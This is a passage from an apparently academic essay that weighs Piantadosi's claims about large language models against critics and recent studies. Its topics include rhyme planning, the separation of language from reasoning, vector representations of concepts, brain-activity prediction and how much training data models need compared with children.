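The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools missed it. Across all the tasks they tried, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts, and they published the successes. They studied only one model, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

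Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They took 85 opening lines for each of two rhymes, averaged the model's internal state at the end of the lines, and computed

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}).$$

Adding the vector $s$ at that one position pushes the model towards the new rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the end. The method usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without it. Nearly all the models came in two versions, one trained only on text and one trained further to follow instructions, and both showed the effect. The result for the text-only versions matters because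 those are the kind of model Piantadosi and Hill were defending.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. They point out that a model isn't necessarily planning just because a future word can be read from its internal state. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, you can predict its output far ahead even though it plans nothing. That caution applies to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which reports that rhyme information can be read at the line break, more so in larger models. To call something planning, Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the words before it.

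They found simple planning of this kind in Qwen-3, a family of open models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The version with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an", and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The smallest versions always wrote "a". In couplets, even the large versions often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and call implicit planning universal, so the two studies partly conflict. The difference may come from method, since a model may be able to write towards a rhyme that researchers have planted but not often do so unprompted.

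Piantadosi and Hill were right that LLMs can plan implicitly, at least over a few words. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" explains little, because choosing a rhyme early is a good way to predict the next word of a poem. But Piantadosi and Hill's idea of pragmatic intent was about what a speaker hopes to achieve by speaking, and they suggested that models implicitly evaluate the consequences of what they say. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" isn't a plan to affect a reader, so Bender and her co-authors could accept every result about rhymes and still say that communicative intent is missing.

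### Language without reasoning

In the chapter, Piantadosi says the models of early 2023 were weak at logic, citing a review by Mahowald and colleagues. He uses this weakness to argue against Chomsky, who regards language as primarily a system for expressing thought. If a system can have excellent grammar and poor logic, then grammar can exist without robust reasoning, and a learner can probably acquire it separately.

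Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Piantadosi cites a review by Fedorenko and Varley of research on aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. People with aphasia can often still do logic and mathematics, find their way around and work out what others are thinking. Brain imaging also suggests that the regions that handle language do little else. This is good evidence that adults can reason without much language, but it doesn't show that they could have learned to reason without it, since most people with aphasia spoke normally before the damage.

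This argument is in some tension with Piantadosi's case against the "stochastic parrot" label. He writes that virtually all the structure of language can come from "a good model of strings, not directly modeling the world", which is close to Bender's own view. He can reply that he means grammatical structure and that meaning needs more, but fluent grammar alone then seems to be weak evidence against her.

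The evidence that LLMs reason poorly is now badly out of date. Keller and Eisenmann note that LLMs reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

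Better reasoning in later models doesn't undo Piantadosi's point about the separation of language and reasoning, because the systems of early 2023 still show that fluent language is possible without reliable logic. The way developers improved the models also fits his view fairly well, since they added training aimed at solving problems to networks that already wrote fluently. The improvement does weaken any suggestion that a language model must stay bad at reasoning. Newer models also complicate his view because they often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which looks at least partly like using language to think. Piantadosi leaves room for this, since he accepts that people sometimes solve problems with language and finds it plausible that language connects other mental abilities. To find out how separate the two are in a current model, researchers would have to check whether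 they can damage its reasoning while leaving its grammar intact, the reverse of what a stroke can do in a person.

The Erdős result is much better evidence than the ant story that a model can go beyond its training text. The search for the ant story couldn't rule out copying, but nobody had disproved the Erdős conjecture before, so the model can't have copied the disproof from its training data. A proof also has to be correct, not just new. The result is only weak evidence about the models Piantadosi was defending in 2022, though, because they learned only to predict words.

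## Language models as theories of human concepts, language and the brain

In his chapter on Chomsky, Piantadosi says that LLMs are scientific theories of language, and better ones than generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, has produced. This is a stronger claim than saying that an LLM's words have meaning or that it plans its rhymes, since a system could do both without working anything like a person. A theory is normally something a person can write down, and an LLM is a very large collection of numbers, but Piantadosi argues that searching for the right numbers is a way of choosing between theories.

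### Fitting parameters as comparing theories

Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance as $1/r$ or as $1/r^2$. Piantadosi suggests putting both possibilities into one formula:

$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

The first law is right if $\alpha$ is 1, and the second is right if $\alpha$ is 0. As an invented example, suppose the measured force at $r=2$ is 0.26. At that distance $1/r$ is 0.5 and $1/r^2$ is 0.25, so $0.26=0.5\alpha+0.25(1-\alpha)$. This gives $\alpha=0.04$, which is close to 0 and so favours the inverse-square law. With many noisy measurements, the physicist would pick the $\alpha$ that makes the data most probable, perhaps with a penalty for complexity. Piantadosi concludes that there is "no bright line" between fitting parameters and advancing a theory.

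He argues that training an LLM follows the same logic. Each setting of the parameters is a candidate account of how text continues, and training searches for a setting that makes the real text probable. The resulting theory may be hard to read. To illustrate this, he rewrites his formula as

$$F(r,\alpha)=\frac{\alpha(r-1)+1}{\log\big((e^r)^r\big)}$$

This is the same function, since the denominator equals $r^2$, but it is no longer obvious which $\alpha$ goes with which law. The same problem arises in an LLM, which has billions of parameters.

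The analogy works best for comparing types of network. Chomsky objected that a system flexible enough to learn anything is like a physical theory that amounts to "Anything goes". Piantadosi replies that a trained model carries out one specific computation, and that networks with equal power in principle perform very differently in practice. Some older designs were much worse at predicting text than networks with an attention mechanism, which is evidence about what the task requires.

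The comparison with physics is weaker in other respects. The physicist wrote both laws into the formula and knew in advance what each value of $\alpha$ would mean, but nobody assigned meanings to an LLM's parameters. Very different parameter settings can also produce nearly the same predictions, so a good fit doesn't show which theory is right. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, remarks that if a model has around $10^{11}$ parameters, one might as well use a living child as the model.

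The choice of data matters too. At $r=1$ both laws predict a force of exactly 1, so no number of measurements there could decide between them. Text may likewise be unable to settle some questions about the mind, if people with different mental grammars would write much the same sentences. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman raise the related question of whether the patterns LLMs find are in what people produce or in how people think. Training directly tests a model only on what people produce.

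### Concepts as vectors

Psychologists have found that human concepts are sometimes graded, sometimes rule-like and sometimes defined by relations, and each finding has inspired its own theory. In their 2024 review, Piantadosi and colleagues similarly argue that vectors can accommodate all three findings.

People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. They show such typicality effects for even numbers too, although these have a strict definition. A vector space can represent typicality by placing "robin" closer to "bird" than "goose" is. For relations, the classic method solves "A is to B as C is to what?" by computing $x=C+(B-A)$. For example, adding the difference between "cars" and "car" to "apple" gives a point near "apples". The review acknowledges that this method has known flaws and that other geometric comparisons match people's analogies better.

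Other concepts depend on small theories. Whether a crowd is a parade depends on why the people are there, how they are walking and where they are going. To account for such concepts, Piantadosi and his colleagues rely on conceptual role. They treat a definition as something a concept's vector helps to generate, not as the concept itself, and cite systems that turn a word's vector into a definition or find the vector that fits a definition. People also make up categories on the spot, such as things you might give someone to celebrate publishing a book. In what Piantadosi and his colleagues describe as an informal test of this category, language models' suggestions included a personalised pen and artwork of the book's cover.

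A harder requirement is to store structured facts, such as which president was born in which state. Adding the vectors for Washington, Virginia, Johnson and Texas won't do, because the sum is the same whoever was born where. Systems called vector symbolic architectures solve this by binding, which in one version means multiplying two vectors element by element. With tiny invented vectors for Washington and Virginia:

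$$(1,-1,1,-1)\odot(1,1,-1,-1)=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

The result represents the fact that Washington was born in Virginia. We can find where he was born by dividing this result by Washington's vector, again element by element. This gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$, the vector for Virginia.

One vector can hold several such facts added together. Dividing the sum by Johnson's vector gives Texas plus a leftover term from the Washington fact, which acts as noise. This works only if the vectors are long. Two random vectors of $n$ entries, each 1 or −1, typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where identical vectors score 1. That is 0.5 for four entries and 0.01 for 10,000.

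The review lists a conflict between binding and typicality among its limits. Binding works best when vectors are random and unrelated, but typicality requires the vectors for "robin" and "bird" to be close together. Piantadosi and his colleagues suggest that each task might use its own transformed version of a shared set of vectors, and they leave the details to future work. They also say that no current model covers the full range of human conceptual ability, and that models can fail badly on simple tasks while doing well on slight variants. They add that nobody knows whether an element of a vector should correspond to a synapse, a neuron or a whole pattern of activity.

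The review makes a good case that vectors could represent human concepts, but it offers weaker evidence that they do, because vectors are flexible enough to also encode the logical rules and symbols of rival theories. Piantadosi and his colleagues welcome this flexibility because they want to unify those theories, but it means that showing vectors can represent a concept rules out very little.

### Predicting brain activity

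Evidence from the brain could narrow the possibilities. Piantadosi cites a 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that transformers, the type of network used in current LLMs, "predict nearly 100% of explainable variance in neural responses to sentences". Schrimpf's team used recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to language and gave the same material to 43 language models. For each model, they fitted a linear formula to predict the brain responses from the model's internal states, then tested it on material left out of the fitting.

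Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers estimate the most variation that any model could predict, call it "explainable", and score models by how much of it they predict. A model can therefore score near 100% and still leave most of the recorded variation unexplained. If only 10% of the total variation were explainable, a model that predicted 9.5% of the total would score 95%.

High scores can also come from fragile methods and overlooked confounds, such as word rate and position. Elliot Murphy and colleagues, in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, cite a 2025 analysis by Hadidi and colleagues that traced many apparent matches between LLMs and brains to these problems. For example, if brain activity rises steadily through a sentence and a model's internal state encodes the position in the sentence, the formula could predict brain activity quite well even if the model and the brain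 had nothing else in common. Murphy and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which transformers predicted responses significantly worse than models built to encode the syntactic relations between words.

So these scores are decent evidence that LLMs' internal states carry some information related to brain activity, but much weaker evidence that LLMs and brains process language in the same way.

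### Does matching behaviour show a shared mechanism?

Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont object to this style of inference in a one-page reply to Piantadosi titled "Modern language models refute nothing". In the postscript to his chapter, Piantadosi illustrates their point by noting that swimming makes you wet, but a wet person might have been in the shower. Likewise, a model that worked as people do would behave like them, but so might one that works differently.

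Piantadosi agrees that his argument isn't deductive and says that very little in science is. If the equations of thermodynamics predict how a steam engine behaves, that is a reason to believe them. He appeals to Bayesian inference, which says how much an observation $E$ should change the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid E)}{P(\text{different}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{same})}{P(E\mid\text{different})}$$

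Suppose a system with our mechanism would certainly produce human-like language. Seeing such language only doubles the odds that a system shares our mechanism if one with a different mechanism would produce it half the time, but multiplies those odds by 100 if it would do so one time in a hundred. Piantadosi is right about the logic, but the strength of his argument depends on how many other mechanisms could produce human-like language, which nobody knows.

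Philip Resnik, also commenting on Futrell and Mahowald, thinks there could be many ways to master language. He imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks use electrical sensing and dolphins use echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence, because hard problems tend to have few good solutions. They add that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. That is a good reason to study LLMs, but it doesn't make LLMs theories of human language.

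Other critics say that LLMs predict without explaining. The linguist Daniel Milway points out that Piantadosi shows ChatGPT turning statements into questions correctly but can't explain how it does so. Jordan Kodner and colleagues make a similar complaint. Piantadosi concedes that nobody yet knows how the models do it, but says they do it very well and almost certainly not in the way Chomsky proposes. He also doubts that every scientific theory has to be intuitively comprehensible. There may be no simple theory of why IBM's shares have a particular price, he says, and the same might be true of language. He adds that generative linguists can't explain how their own principles are encoded in brains or genomes.

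The last point is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation, though better tools might. In his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Raphaël Millière describes running a model on two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and copying part of its internal state from one run into the other. If that part represents the subject's number, the verb should change exactly as a proposed algorithm predicts. If an LLM passed many such tests, linguists would have an explanation to compare with their own.

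Kodner and colleagues also ask whether the biases that engineers build into better networks are Chomsky's universal grammar under another name. Piantadosi thinks they are only if they are innate, specific to language and of the form Chomsky proposed.

### Katzir's tests of human-likeness

Katzir tests whether LLMs make the distinctions that people make. In April 2023, he asked GPT-4 which of two sentences was better English. They were built like these:

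- "The singer that Anna met and that Ben will ask Carl about has left."
- "The singer that Anna met and that Ben will ask Carl about the weather has left."

The first is acceptable, but the second is not, because "the singer" has no role in the part about Ben. GPT-4 preferred the second kind of sentence. Katzir and his colleagues had earlier tested four other LLMs on the same rule, and all four failed.

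He also argues that LLMs can't separate what is grammatical from what is likely. When GPT-4 was asked to choose between "are" and "destroys" to continue "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", it chose "are", although the subject is a single duck. Futrell and Mahowald agree that probability isn't the same as grammaticality. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$, but gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about $2^{-55}$, 64 times lower, because the second sentence uses rarer words. They recommend comparing sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". GPT-2 gives the grammatical version the higher probability in nearly all such pairs. This shows that the model is sensitive to grammar, but not that it has a notion of correctness separate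 from probability.

Katzir's third argument concerns sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People struggle with these because their working memory is limited, and they often succeed when given more time. When Katzir told GPT-3.5 to think a bit longer, it gave the same confused answer. He concludes that an LLM's mistakes reflect gaps in its knowledge, never a shortage of resources. This argument is much weaker now, because developers train models to write out intermediate steps, which often improves their answers.

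Piantadosi replies to critics that single sentences can't decide between theories. He wants linguists to turn their theories into working programs and score them on the same tests. He complains that generative linguists hadn't entered one such test, SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical constructions on which a version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90%. His demand for shared tests is reasonable, but a model can outscore every rival on a test and still be a poor account of people.

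The two also disagree about patterns across languages. No known language has a word like the invented "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. Words such as "every" and "most" only require you to check the boys. Katzir says that nothing in an LLM would lead us to expect this. Piantadosi replies that such patterns can follow from more general principles, such as ease of learning, and cites several papers. Katzir answers that, as those papers make clear, nobody has yet derived this particular pattern that way.

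### How much text a learner needs

Katzir says it wouldn't matter if a later GPT passed his tests, because his point is about what a learner picks up from the amount of language a child hears, and LLMs get vastly more. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) converts training data into years of childhood, assuming that a child hears about 30,000 words a day. GPT-2's roughly 8 billion training tokens come to 730 years, and the 9 trillion used to train a small Llama model come to more than 820,000 years.

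Piantadosi accepts that the amount of text models need is probably their most important limitation as accounts of how children learn. But he thinks they use most of that text to learn meaning and facts about the world, which children can also learn in other ways. He cites a study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words encoded most of the syntactic and semantic features tested. A child who hears 30,000 words a day would hear that many in one to nine years. He also predicted that models would learn language from human-sized data with only small changes to their design.

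That prediction hasn't yet come true. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train models on at most about 100 million words, and Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport report in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald that these models have so far performed worse than people. More data doesn't always help. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time and almost all the others did worse than chance, although the models had probably seen far more Icelandic than any child.

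Children also go beyond their input. Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman point to deaf children in Nicaragua, who turned a rudimentary sign system into a full language over a few generations of pupils. A learner that only matched the statistics of its input wouldn't do this. This evidence suggests that children bring something to the task that current LLMs lack, though it doesn't show that they have an innate grammar.

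### Middle positions since 2025

Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that LLMs are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that LLMs make linguistic theory obsolete, citing Piantadosi for the second. They think LLMs are model systems, much as mice are in medicine, and show that a learner can acquire grammatical structure without starting from explicit rules. Piantadosi is not listed as an author of any of the 25 commentaries on their article. His view is somewhat less extreme than they suggest, since he expects some of Chomsky's ideas, such as hierarchical structure, to survive inside the networks, and wants linguists and machine learning researchers to work together.

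Resnik thinks even the term "model system" is too generous to LLMs. Scientists use mice to study tumours because they already know that mice and people share the relevant genetic pathways, and nobody has shown the equivalent for LLMs. He would use LLMs as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is.

Ziv and colleagues, who include Katzir, distinguish two claims. The "LLM Theory", which they attribute to Piantadosi, is that current LLMs are good theories of human language. The "Proxy View" is that they aren't, but that their success makes it more plausible that some other theory without strong innate grammar is right. Ziv and colleagues reject the LLM Theory and find no support for the Proxy View in the phenomena they examined, though they think LLMs could in principle provide some. Piantadosi's chapter contains both claims. He needs only the Proxy View, which is much easier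 to defend, when he says that LLMs have shown what is possible without built-in grammar.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, set out what it would take for a model to explain human thinking. They say researchers should adapt a human experiment so that the model does an equivalent task, state how the model's output corresponds to a human measurement, and compare the two. Researchers should then repeat the comparison across different models to find out which features are needed for the match. To compare models with human reading times, researchers commonly assume that people read a word more slowly when a model assigns it a lower probability. Larger models usually predict text better, but they don't always predict reading times better. This complicates Piantadosi's physics analogy, because the parameters that best fit the text may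 not be the ones that best fit human behavior.

Shah and colleagues conclude that matching behaviour alone is not enough. Piantadosi could accept most of this, since he also recommends treating each design as a hypothesis and altering parts of a network to see what changes.

### Inferring hidden states from behaviour

His recent work is on the more general question of what behaviour can reveal about the mechanism behind it. In April 2026 he was due to give a MIAI–PRAIRIE seminar talk previewing a forthcoming book on inferring hidden states from behaviour. He says this approach also points to a way of understanding LLMs. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 paper by Piantadosi and the psychologist Randy Gallistel for the underlying idea that enough data about performance can reveal a system's formal structure, whether the system is a brain or a neural network.

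A turnstile is a simple example. If you push it before paying, it stays locked, but if you push it after inserting a coin, it turns. Since the same push has two different results, the turnstile must have at least two internal states. You can work this out without opening it, but you can't tell whether a metal catch or a computer chip keeps track of the coin. If the approach can be extended to language, it would partly answer Rawski and Baumont, because behaviour could show which states a speaker or an LLM must distinguish and how each leads to the next. It would not explain how a brain or a network produces those states.
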